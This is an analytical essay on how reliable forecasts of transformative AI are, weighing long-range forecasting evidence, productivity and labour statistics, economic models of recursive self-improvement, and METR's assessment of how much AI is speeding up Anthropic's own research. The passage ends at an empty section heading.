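Most of the resolved AI forecasts covered a few years at most. The best evidence on longer-range forecasts comes from world politics. In 1988 and 1997, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked specialists and other well-informed people how likely particular countries were to declare nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about changes to national borders. The last questions resolved in 2022, and *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reported the scores.

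On nuclear weapons, the specialists had an average Brier score of 0.034 (lower is better), against 0.057 for the others. They also beat a formula that used the true frequency of change, which nobody could have known at the time. On borders, the specialists scored 0.097 and the others 0.092, too small a difference to be meaningful. Accuracy fell on both topics as forecasts extended further into the future, but errors grew two and a half times as fast for borders, where expertise gave no advantage.

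These results count against the view that nobody can forecast decades ahead. They also correct a popular summary of Tetlock's earlier work, that experts do no better than chimpanzees throwing darts. Tetlock and colleagues say he never showed this. But the evidence is thin, because only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and they answered in a hurry. Tetlock and colleagues also chose topics that change slowly and have known causes, to give the forecasters a reasonable chance of success. Nuclear specialists could study decades of successful and abandoned weapons programmes, but forecasters of transformative AI have no earlier arrivals to study.

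The long time horizon is only part of what makes transformative AI hard to forecast. In data from two public forecasting sites, niplav found that predictions made long before the answer was known were generally less accurate. Yet questions with more time between opening and resolution received more accurate forecasts overall, perhaps because people tend to choose easier subjects for them. Transformative AI is hard to forecast mainly because it has no precedent, and this would still make it hard if the deadline were next year.

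Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, points out that nobody had tested superforecasters over such long periods, and that there was little evidence that their skill extended to technical fields or unprecedented events. The superforecasters' answers in the 2022 tournament on existential risk and in a later survey support her caution. In the survey, the median superforecaster gave a 3.8% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, but only a 3% chance that it would do so before 2100. The second period includes the first, so its probability cannot be lower.

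The forecasts that matter most also cannot be scored until their dates arrive. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* looked for lessons in old forecasts of ten years or more and found that many were too imprecise to judge. Precise probabilities allow only limited scoring along the way. Suppose one forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2030 and another gives it 5%. If it arrives by then, the evidence favours the first forecaster by ten to one. If it doesn't, the evidence favours the second by about two to one. Earlier dates provide even less evidence. If the first forecaster gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2026 and the second gave it 0.5%, its not arriving by then would favour the second by only about 1.1 to one.

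### What company insiders know

Leaders of AI companies see the next generation of models before anyone else. 80,000 Hours counts them among the people who have been most right about recent progress, but notes that they are selected for optimism about AI and have funding to raise.

A statement is weaker evidence the more likely the speaker would be to make it if it were false. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a company leader would announce that AGI is near if it is, and a 60% chance if it isn't, because such announcements attract investors and staff. The announcement then multiplies the odds that AGI is near by 1.5, which raises a 20% probability to 27%. The leader may be sincere, because optimists are more likely than others to found AI companies. This optimism affects the calculation in the same way as exaggeration.

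Outside checks make private information more useful. METR does not sell AI models, so it was less likely than Anthropic to report an acceleration that wasn't there, and people should have given its report more weight than the company's word. This answers Mowshowitz's complaint in thezvi that people should not have waited for METR's report before believing the companies.

Insiders also have less of an advantage when they forecast effects outside the laboratory. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, believes that AI could displace half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years. Early access to a model lets insiders see what it can do, but employers, customers and courts also affect how many entry-level workers keep their jobs. Statisticians can at least count jobs, but the forecast would be easier to score if it defined displacement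 and gave a probability instead of "could".

### Predicting AI and predicting its effects

In November 2026 the writer Richard Hanania divided the industry's forecasts into two claims, that AI would get much better very fast and that it would transform the world. He thinks the people who made the first claim were clearly right. This makes him more puzzled about the second, because he doesn't see the growth or the job losses that should have followed.

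Narayanan and Kapoor make the same distinction within a single forecaster's record. They call Kokotajlo's 2021 predictions about the technology "eerily accurate" but say his predictions about its social effects were mostly in the wrong direction, which he conceded in a podcast with one of them. They attribute the difference to the number of steps between a model and its effects. Companies have to turn the model into products, people have to learn to use them, and organisations and laws have to adapt. Better models speed up some of these steps very little. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of delaying an upgrade are well known. In their original essay, which Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* examines, Narayanan and Kapoor expected transformative effects to take decades.

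The American productivity figures are compatible with their view. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that output per hour rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter (the 3.6% is one quarter's growth at an annual rate). Since late 2019 it has grown by 2.2% a year, up from 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019. Four Federal Reserve Board economists judge in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) that most of this pickup began before generative AI and that AI has contributed little so far. For comparison, one definition of transformative AI requires economic growth to become ten times faster.

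Some sectors and uses show larger gains. FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) shows that productivity in the information sector has grown much faster than in the economy as a whole since generative AI appeared. *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’* (Lichtenberg, March 2026) reports that Goldman found gains of about 30% in two specific uses but no link across the economy. Large local gains are consistent with the lack of an economy-wide link. If an industry with 5% of output raises its productivity growth by five percentage points, national growth rises by only a quarter of a point, which is easy to miss among ordinary fluctuations.

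The job market shows little disruption. The Straits Times' *US likely added a solid 90,000 jobs in November* (2026) reports that economists expected unemployment to stay at 4.1%. Employers had added an average of 86,000 jobs a month up to October, up from 9,700 in 2025, and some of the increase came from building data centres. An October analysis by the Yale Budget Lab found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). Carollo and colleagues see some evidence of an effect on people early in their careers, but Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* calls it premature to claim harm to particular groups.

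Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, summarise a survey of American executives as showing that firms' use of AI is broad but shallow. The executives also perceived larger productivity gains than their firms' figures showed. Carollo and colleagues find that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. AI's effects are also hard to measure. Highfill and Samuels (2026), of the agency that compiles the American national accounts, note that the accounts have no line for AI. They found in their main model that AI raises productivity, but the result weakened when they changed their assumption about when AI became widespread.

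AI companies' revenue slightly complicates the division between good forecasts of capability and bad forecasts of impact. Revenue measures an effect on the world, because it depends on what customers will pay for, and in 2025 it grew much faster than survey respondents had expected. But customers can spend a great deal on tools that have yet to change how much those customers produce.

### If the effects come only after a threshold

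People with short timelines can reply that they expect ordinary economic statistics at this stage, because the large effects will come only when people no longer have to fill AI's gaps. Suppose a project takes 100 hours of human work and AI does some of it instantly. If people still have to do 50 hours, they can complete twice as many projects in the same time. With 10 hours left they can complete ten times as many, and with one hour left a hundred times as many, so most of the gain comes from automating the last few hours.

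This is a good reason not to treat today's statistics as a refutation. But the same arithmetic implies that output per hour doubles once AI does half the work. People who use the argument should therefore expect sizeable gains well before the threshold, at least in firms that have handed AI a large share of their work. If such firms do not produce more, something else is limiting their output. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is common. In their experience, AI often speeds up parts of a job that were not causing the delay, because earlier technology had already made those parts quick.

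Layoffs may also come late because employers hold off until a recession. Human Resources Director's *AI's productivity payoff is real but narrow* (2026) describes Goldman Sachs research suggesting that wider job losses tend to come only then. It also reports that output per worker is rising fast in a few industries that use AI heavily, while their payrolls shrink. If this explanation is right, the next recession should destroy more jobs in occupations exposed to AI than in similar occupations that are not exposed, and those jobs should not return in the recovery.

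The claim that transformation will quickly follow once AI crosses a threshold is testable only if it comes with a specific threshold, a date for reaching it, and a limit on how long the effects may take. The AI Futures Project has supplied the first two by forecasting a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. If one appears and productivity is still growing at about 2% a year well into the 2030s, that claim will have been wrong. If none appears by 2030, the forecast of the threshold will have been wrong, whatever happens to the economy. Without these details, no number of uneventful years could show the claim to be wrong.

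### The same tests for sceptics

In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus argues that forecasts of imminent AGI have been badly wrong, and worries that people will ignore the warnings when real AGI does arrive. He approvingly quotes another writer's claim that almost all predictions by people who warn of AI catastrophe have been wrong. Some of these predictions did fail, but the dates for many of the best-known ones have not passed, and a forecast of AGI by 2030 can't yet be counted as wrong.

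Marcus has also made falsifiable claims. In the summer of 2025 he listed weaknesses of language models, such as inventing facts and breaking the rules of chess, and wrote that expecting companies to solve all of them within 24 to 36 months "beggars belief". This is a fairly safe prediction, because a single weakness left unsolved in the summer of 2028 would make him right. In the same list he made the riskier claim that he saw no evidence of AI outcompeting human scientists except in menial work such as autocomplete for coding. Carollo and colleagues now cite the apparent resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics, as an example of AI speeding up research.

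Other cautious forecasters have been wrong in the same direction. According to 80,000 Hours, published AI researchers in 2022 did not expect AI to write simple Python code until about 2027, but it could do so by 2024 at the latest. Such errors are a reason to trust the forecasters' methods less, but they don't show that the opposite forecast is true. If a sceptic's predictions have been no better than coin flips, the next one provides no information, and the listener should rely on the other evidence. A sceptic's prediction of late arrival would be evidence for early arrival only if the sceptic were wrong more often than chance on questions of that kind.

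A sceptic who used to predict that progress would stop, and now predicts that its effects will be slow, has moved from the first hypothesis in the Bayesian example to the second. The second may still be true, but the sceptic can't claim to have been right all along. Narayanan and Kapoor set out the second hypothesis in 2025 and have made testable predictions. They told the AI Futures forecasters that 2027 would be much like 2025. They also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. They concede that they are more likely to be wrong if anyone achieves recursive self-improvement, though they doubt that it would remove the obstacles outside the technology.

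### When to defer to a record

People who have predicted benchmark scores well deserve a lot of weight when they forecast next year's scores, because the question closely resembles the ones they answered before. But extrapolating past trends may work as well. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the combined forecasts in the 2022 tournament were much more accurate than a typical participant's, but did not outperform extrapolation.

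Forecasters with good records disagree widely about transformative AI, so a good record is not enough to decide whom to follow. In October 2022 the tournament's superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2030. Three months later Samotsvety, another group with a strong forecasting record, gave AGI a 31% chance by the same year. ChatGPT came out between the two forecasts and the definitions differed, but these differences can hardly explain the whole gap. Samotsvety's members had studied AI more closely, and were also more likely to have joined because they thought AI was important. The Forecasting Research Institute also found no correlation between participants' accuracy on short-term questions and their beliefs about existential risk, so selecting the most accurate participants would not have favoured either higher or lower estimates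 of that risk.

How far a reader should defer to a forecaster with a good record depends on how likely the forecaster's skill is to carry over to transformative AI. Suppose a reader puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at 10%, and a forecaster with an excellent record on benchmarks puts it at 60%. If the reader thinks there is a 20% chance that the forecaster's skill carries over, and would otherwise stay at 10%, the combined estimate is 20% (0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 10%). If the chance of carry-over is 50%, the estimate is 35%. To reach an estimate of 50%, the reader would have to be 80% sure that skill at predicting test scores extends to an event nobody has forecast successfully, and the evidence on long-range forecasting is too limited to justify that confidence.

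Mowshowitz dismisses arguments about who was wrong before, writing that "What matters is what happens next." A forecaster's record is a poor substitute for the reasons behind a forecast when readers can examine those reasons. It is most useful to people who can't assess the reasons. Readers who can assess them should defer less. If a forecaster's argument has already persuaded them, they should not raise their estimate again because the argument has produced accurate forecasts before.

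## What an account of self-improvement must show

Most forecasts of transformative AI within five years depend on recursive self-improvement, so an assessment of the reasons for short timelines, and not only of the forecasters' records, should start there. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, so that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) collects the many other terms and definitions that followed. A July note from METR (2026) describes the resulting confusion. Some people call it recursive self-improvement whenever AI contributes to better AI, while others require feedback strong enough to make progress faster than exponential, or AI that develops its successors without people. AI systems already help write the code for new ones, so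 recursive self-improvement in the weakest sense is under way, but this does not establish either stronger claim.

"AI will improve AI" is really a chain of claims, and each of them could be false while the ones before it are true.

1. AI does tasks that are part of AI research.
2. This raises the total output of research.
3. More research output yields better algorithms.
4. Better algorithms yield AI that does more research.
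5. The gain from each round does not shrink too fast.

AI might write code ten times as fast while researchers still wait a week for an experiment to finish, so total research output hardly rises. Output might rise but consist of small refinements. Better algorithms might make models cheaper to run, or better at mathematics, without making them better researchers. The self-improvement loop might also work but produce smaller gains each time, because the easy improvements come first.

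### The standard model

Economists usually study the fifth claim with an equation adapted from Charles Jones's 1995 model of innovation. Let A be software efficiency, which is how much AI work a fixed amount of computing power can do, and let R be research effort. Then

growth rate of A = k × Rᵃ × A⁻ᵇ

where k is a constant. The exponent a is how strongly progress responds to effort. It is usually below 1, since people who work at the same time partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent b is how much harder improvements become to find as software gets better.

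The returns to research, r, equal a/b. If effort doubles, software can double r times before progress falls back to its earlier rate. If r is 2, for example, one doubling of effort yields two doublings of software.

Now suppose that AI supplies all the effort, and that software twice as efficient lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. R then grows in proportion to A, and A grows at a rate proportional to Aᵃ⁻ᵇ. Growth speeds up if a is larger than b, that is, if r is above 1. If r is below 1, growth slows even though the AI researchers keep multiplying. Each doubling of A takes 2ᵇ⁻ᵃ times as long as the one before. The table shows the total time in months when a is 1 and the first doubling takes three months.

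| Doublings of software efficiency | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.5 | 9 | 7.5 |
| 6 | 43 | 18 | 11.6 |
| 10 | 160 | 30 | 14.4 |

If r is 0.7, each doubling of software efficiency takes 35% longer than the last. If r is 1.4, each doubling takes 18% less time, and efficiency would in theory become infinite in under 17 months. Real software has limits, so r must eventually fall.

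The exponent a also matters, though r gets most of the attention. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) uses typical values that amount to an a of 0.3. With that value, ten doublings take 46 months when r is 0.7 and 23 months when r is 1.4, so the two cases are much closer together.

An r below 1 rules out a runaway loop but not a short timeline, because software can still improve a great deal as progress slows. Suppose that full automation of AI research immediately makes software progress eight times as fast, which is Davidson and Houlden's middle estimate, and that a is 0.3 and r is 0.7. Progress slows with every doubling, but it doesn't return to its old pace until software has doubled about 23 times, a ten-millionfold improvement. If software hits no limit first, this takes 28 months, compared with 70 at the old pace.

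*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) similarly separates speed from self-amplification. It defines a reproduction number for AI research, like the one for an epidemic, which compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which progress gets harder. If the number is 0.6, an extra 10% improvement leads to a further 6%, then 3.6%, and so on, for a total of about 25%. If it is 1.2, the further gains are 12%, then 14.4%, and they keep growing without end. Progress can be fast while the number is below 1, because people and chips are driving it, and the number can pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration. The speed of progress therefore doesn't show whether the feedback sustains itself.

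### The case for a software explosion

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson make the best-known case that r is above 1 in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They argue that AI could improve a great deal through software alone, on existing chips, which answers sceptics' frequent objection that chip factories take years to build. Soon after AI could do all AI research, they argue, a company could run far more automated researchers than there are leading human ones, and progress would jump. Whether it then kept accelerating would depend on r. They find that AI software has probably improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown, which would put r above 1 and could make progress dramatic within months.

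The best data come from computer vision. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* estimates r at about 1.4 for the efficiency of training image-recognition systems. Davidson and Houlden adjust this figure for what would be different when AI does the research on a fixed stock of chips.

| Step | Estimate of r after the step |
|---|---|
| Computer vision data | 1.4 |
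| More efficient training also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after the initial training | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can no longer exploit ever larger hardware | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen as software nears its limits | 1.2 |

Each step is reasonable, but the result depends on all of them. The step from 1.4 to 2.8 assumes a factor of 2, a compromise between about 1.7 from toy experiments and 2.5 from studies of human productivity. Using only the toy experiments, which Davidson and Houlden trust more, lowers the final figure to about 1.0. Leaving out the improvements made after initial training lowers it to about 0.8. Davidson and Houlden give a range of 0.4 to 3.6 to reflect this uncertainty. They put the chance that progress would accelerate after the initial jump at about 60%, but this is just the share of their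 range above 1 on a logarithmic scale.

A simpler way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, put both at about threefold a year, which gives an r of 1. But they list estimates of algorithmic progress ranging from 1.5-fold a year for small models to tenfold a year for all methods together. With the same growth in effort, these give r values of 0.4 and 2.1.

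Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill conclude in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) that estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models all give considerable probability to an r above 1, but rest on weak data and misspecified models. One difficulty is that staff and computing power grew together, so past data can't separate their effects, just as past data couldn't distinguish Moore's law from Wright's. If computing power caused much of the past gains, adding researchers, human or artificial, without adding computing power would achieve less than the estimates imply.

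Davidson and Houlden feed their estimates into a simulation, which gives about a 60% chance that software improvements alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that they would compress more than ten. On the forum LessWrong, a commenter on *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* worried that readers would mistake the formal presentation for evidence. Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in its exact numbers. The model is useful for seeing which assumptions matter, but it can't be used to estimate when the explosion would start, because it begins on the day that AI can do all of AI research.

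### Work that AI does not speed up

Before that day, AI speeds up some of the work and leaves the rest alone. The computer engineer Gene Amdahl gave the rule for such cases in 1967. If a share p of the work runs s times as fast, the whole runs

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast. If 80% of the work runs 12 times as fast, the remaining work takes 20% of the original time and the accelerated part takes 6.7%, so the whole runs 3.75 times as fast. Speeding up the same 80% a thousandfold would bring the total only to just under 5. Reducing the untouched share from 20% to 10%, with the rest still running 12 times as fast, would bring it to 5.7.

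So it matters a great deal whether better AI only does the same tasks faster or also takes over new ones. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models the two effects separately. In its model, a 1% improvement in technology yields η% more AI research from the same computing power and reduces the share of tasks that only people can do by μ%. If μ is 0.5, doubling the technology level cuts a human-only share of 20% to about 14%, which raises Amdahl's ceiling on the speedup from 5 to about 7. If μ is zero, the ceiling stays at 5 however efficient the software becomes.

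Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should revise long timelines once AI has automated more than half of AI research. Automating half of the work at most doubles its speed, so passing that mark would confirm the first claim in the chain and part of the second but would not establish a self-improvement loop.

The tasks that AI takes over may also be the ones that offer the fewest further improvements. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that picks only the low-hanging apples. METR tested this on a standard exercise, speeding up the training of a small language model. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the agent found cheap improvements at first, but its progress roughly stopped after it had spent a few thousand dollars. Human contributors kept finding improvements, at a cost of about $2,500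 for each further 1% of speed. This was a single run on a problem that people had already improved a lot, so it may understate what agents can do on less-studied problems. But if this result is typical, a company can't get more discoveries simply by running more copies of an agent, and the third claim fails where the loop depends on it.

Amdahl's law is too pessimistic in one respect, because it assumes that researchers would keep working as they do now. If thinking took almost no time, they could plan their experiments much more carefully and run fewer of them.

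### Labour and computing power

How far researchers can replace experiments with thought is the main dispute between supporters and critics of a software explosion. Economists measure it by the *elasticity of substitution*, σ. If σ is 2 and labour becomes 1% cheaper relative to computing power, companies use 2% more labour for each unit of computing power. With equal weights on labour L and computing power K, research effort is

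R = (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

When σ is 0.5, this becomes R = 2/(1/L + 1/K). If L and K both start at 1, so does R. If L then grows without limit while K stays at 1, 1/L approaches zero and R approaches 2, so unlimited AI labour at most doubles research output. The table gives research output for other elasticities, with computing power held fixed.

| σ | Labour × 10 | Labour × 100 | Unlimited labour |
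|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 7.5 | 512 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | No limit |

In practice, an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.9 behaves much more like 1 than like 0.5. Any value below 1 puts a ceiling on output, which is why people often treat 1 as the dividing line, but at 0.9 the ceiling is so high that other limits would probably stop progress first.

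Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They compared each company's computing power per employee with changes in the price of computing relative to wages. Their first version gave a σ of 2.58, which would mean that labour could easily replace computing power. Their second gave −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

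The two versions differ on what researchers need. In the first, they need raw computing power. Its price fell sharply relative to wages, and companies shifted their spending towards it, as one would expect if it could replace staff. In the second, they need experiments close to the size of the company's best models. Those models grew so fast that each experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though chips got cheaper. On this version, companies shifted their spending towards something whose relative price was rising, as one would expect if research couldn't proceed without it.

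Whitfill and Wu do not choose between the versions. The first has better data, but accounting for model size changed the result, which should not have happened if the first version were right. The data could hardly settle the question, since there are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Because they lacked records, Whitfill and Wu also assumed that every company's research computing was always a third of its training computing. Cunningham and colleagues cite a different estimate for OpenAI in 2024, in which about 90% of research and development computing went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. Using the wrong ratio does not matter if the true ratio stayed constant, but if it changed, the second version could be badly wrong, because it treats the number of large experiments a company could run as fixed.

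The disagreement affects the size of the initial jump. In Davidson and Houlden's scenario, AI replaces each researcher with 30 equally able systems that think 30 times as fast, which amounts to 900 times as much labour. With σ equal to 1, which *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) had also assumed, their simple formula makes software progress 15 times as fast. With σ at 0.5 and equal weights, the same increase in labour would less than double the pace. Davidson and Houlden use a middle estimate of 8 times, based partly on a survey in which five AI researchers guessed that such systems would make overall progress between 2 and 20 times as fast.

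Several researchers associated with Epoch AI have pressed the objection about computing power. Davidson and Houlden report that Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubted that a software explosion would last beyond a tenfold gain in algorithms. Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have also reduced the computing power needed for experiments and training runs, so a fixed stock of chips can support more of them, and training runs that now take months could get shorter. But Whitfill and Wu point out that if experiments have to be nearly as large as the best model, and a company uses every gain in efficiency to improve that model, the number of experiments it can run stays the same. The company could instead use the gain to shrink its training runs, but it can't also use that gain to improve the model.

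The central dispute is whether small experiments show what will work in large models. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that the efficiency of initial training grew about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. If many algorithms help only at larger scales, they will stop producing gains when computing power stops growing. However, researchers may have found algorithms that suit ever larger models because they expected models to keep growing. If the supply of chips were fixed, they would have a reason to look for other kinds.

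### The strength of the loop in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues avoid guessing σ by asking how strong the loop is now. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if progress gets faster as software improves, even with no growth in human labour, chips or other outside inputs. Their condition multiplies three elasticities, each of which is the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another:

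returns to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1

In the standard model, AI does all the research and its output grows in proportion to its software, so the last two multiply to 1 and the remaining condition is that r is above 1. Today people and experiments still supply much of the effort, so the response to better AI is weaker.

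Cunningham and colleagues measure capability on the ECI. Judging by past models, doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 ECI points. If r is 1, doubling efficiency requires doubling research effort, so the loop sustains itself only if a 4.5-point gain doubles research effort, or raises it by roughly 15% per point.

To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compared two Anthropic models that are 16 points apart, one from February 2025 and one from 2026. At the start of that period, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. By the end, Anthropic's staff reported that it made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. They conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for a self-sustaining acceleration, but appear to be strengthening.

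The fourfold figure is probably too high, which supports the verdict, because it comes from the staff's own estimates and covers only human tasks, which are a part of research. But the verdict depends on an r of 1. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, the highest estimate, r is 2.1 and the threshold drops to about 7% a point, below the 9%. The 9% is also an average over sixteen points. If staff were only 1.2 times as productive at the halfway point, the second eight points multiplied their productivity by 3.3, or about 16% a point, which is above even the original threshold. In METR's note, two of the economists who worked on the paper call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

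Spending data offer another way to estimate the same quantity. If a company divides its research budget sensibly, the share it spends on an input reflects how much that input adds. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from 2023 data that a 1% rise in capability is worth as much as running 0.15% to 0.3% more AI researchers. Even at 0.3%, a company would have to spend about half of its research budget on running AI to reach the 15% threshold. No company publishes that share. The 2023 data are old, but the calculation identifies a figure that outsiders could ask companies to disclose.

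An acceleration could also be real but confined to part of the work. Cunningham and colleagues describe a system in which two processes each account for half of the computing cost. If AI makes one of them a hundred times as efficient and leaves the other alone, the total cost falls only by about half and the acceleration ends. Algorithms are most likely to improve this way when a computer can score each attempt. Self-improvement might even sustain itself in such work while abilities that matter elsewhere in the economy improve at the old pace. That would produce a superhuman optimiser of training code but not transformative AI.

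In another, slower loop, better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which make better AI. This loop could push the total above 1 even if the software loop alone did not, though the limits on chips and electricity would apply to it.

### What to measure

The table lists what a mechanistic account of self-improvement would have to measure. The values come from the calculations above, so they are only rough guides.

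| Quantity | Supports a short timeline | Counts against one | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of research that only people can do | Falls below about 5% and keeps falling | Stays near 20%, which limits the speed-up to five | No agreed figure |
| Elasticity between labour and computing power (σ) | About 0.9 or higher | 0.5 or lower, which limits the gain to double | Whitfill and Wu: 2.6 or about zero |
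| Returns to research (r) with computing power fixed | Above 1, or slightly below after a large initial jump | Well below 1, with a small initial jump | Davidson and Houlden: 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Rise in total research effort per ECI point | Above 15% and rising | Stays well below 15% as models improve | Cunningham and colleagues: probably under 9% on average |
| Share of research spending that goes on running AI | Half or more | Stays small as models improve | Unpublished |
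| Improvement possible before software reaches its limits | Many factors of ten | About one factor of ten | Davidson and Houlden guess 6 to 16 |
| Gains in work that a computer can't score | Keep pace with gains in coding | Lag further and further behind | Little direct measurement |

An unfavorable value in one row can cancel favorable values in the others. If σ is 0.5, for example, the number of AI researchers a company can run hardly matters. A short timeline that relied only on present trends continuing could still hold, but its supporters could no longer expect self-improvement to make those trends much steeper. Even if every row had a favorable value, estimating a date would require measuring how fast each quantity is changing.

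The most obvious need is for a better estimate of σ, because Whitfill and Wu give two different ones. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, or, more cheaply, ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. Doubling may be too small a change to ask about. With equal weights, twice the researchers would raise output by 33% if σ is 0.5 and by 46% if it is 2, and few managers could guess that precisely. The difference is larger with ten times the researchers, which would multiply output by 1.8 if σ is 0.5 and by 4.3 if it is 2.

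## Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

Most frontier AI research happens inside a few companies, so outsiders have had little data on how strong the self-improvement loop is. METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, is the closest look any outsider has had. It covers how fast Anthropic's models are improving, how much of any speed-up comes from AI, and whether anything is about to stop it.

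### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. According to the extracts in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, its staff saw test scores for unreleased models, records of algorithmic efficiency and training compute, headcount, spending on AI agents, counts of merged code and internal surveys. They also interviewed about 15 key employees. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access to their models.

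The main public result comes from METR's analysis of Anthropic's capability index, the AECI. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before it, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours reports that METR repeated the analysis with other statistical methods, with other sets of benchmarks and with some models left out, and that almost every version still gave a ratio of about two.

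The result depends partly on models that nobody outside Anthropic can test. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. Someone who looks only at public models can still read the chart as a single jump when Anthropic built Mythos, with the old pace before and after it. The system card (a model's technical documentation) for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 gave a speed-up of 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes the newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

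METR judges that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Its staff disagreed, but most of those on the project came to hold this view and had not expected to. uncutnews' *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German reprint of the opening of METR's report, includes METR's explanation that a marked acceleration would be surprising because improvements get harder to find and progress depends on growing computing power. Some other input would probably have to grow a great deal to make up for both.

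METR also gives reasons why its estimate of 1.9 could be too high or too low. It could be too high because the AECI consists of tasks that are easy to check, and messier work may not have sped up as much. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow. If the normal pace was 20% faster than METR measured, for example, the estimate would fall to about 1.6. The estimate could be too low because some growth rates seem to have risen again recently, and the index has sometimes understated real progress. For instance, scores on mathematics tests have barely accelerated while AI has been solving famous open problems.

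Anthropic's own statements have moved closer to METR's. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that the company's August risk report described research as significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. The September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic had publicly put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2" and that METR got 1.97 from the company's private numbers, so the statement was barely true. The exact figure matters because Anthropic has promised much stronger security and monitoring once AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In a November filing for its stock-market listing, it said it had crossed that threshold, based on its present pace and what it expects from its next models.

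The assessment's biggest weakness is that readers can't check it, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence from the full report of about 100 pages. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI is speeding up the work, and promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis in the following weeks.

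### Separating AI's contribution from other causes

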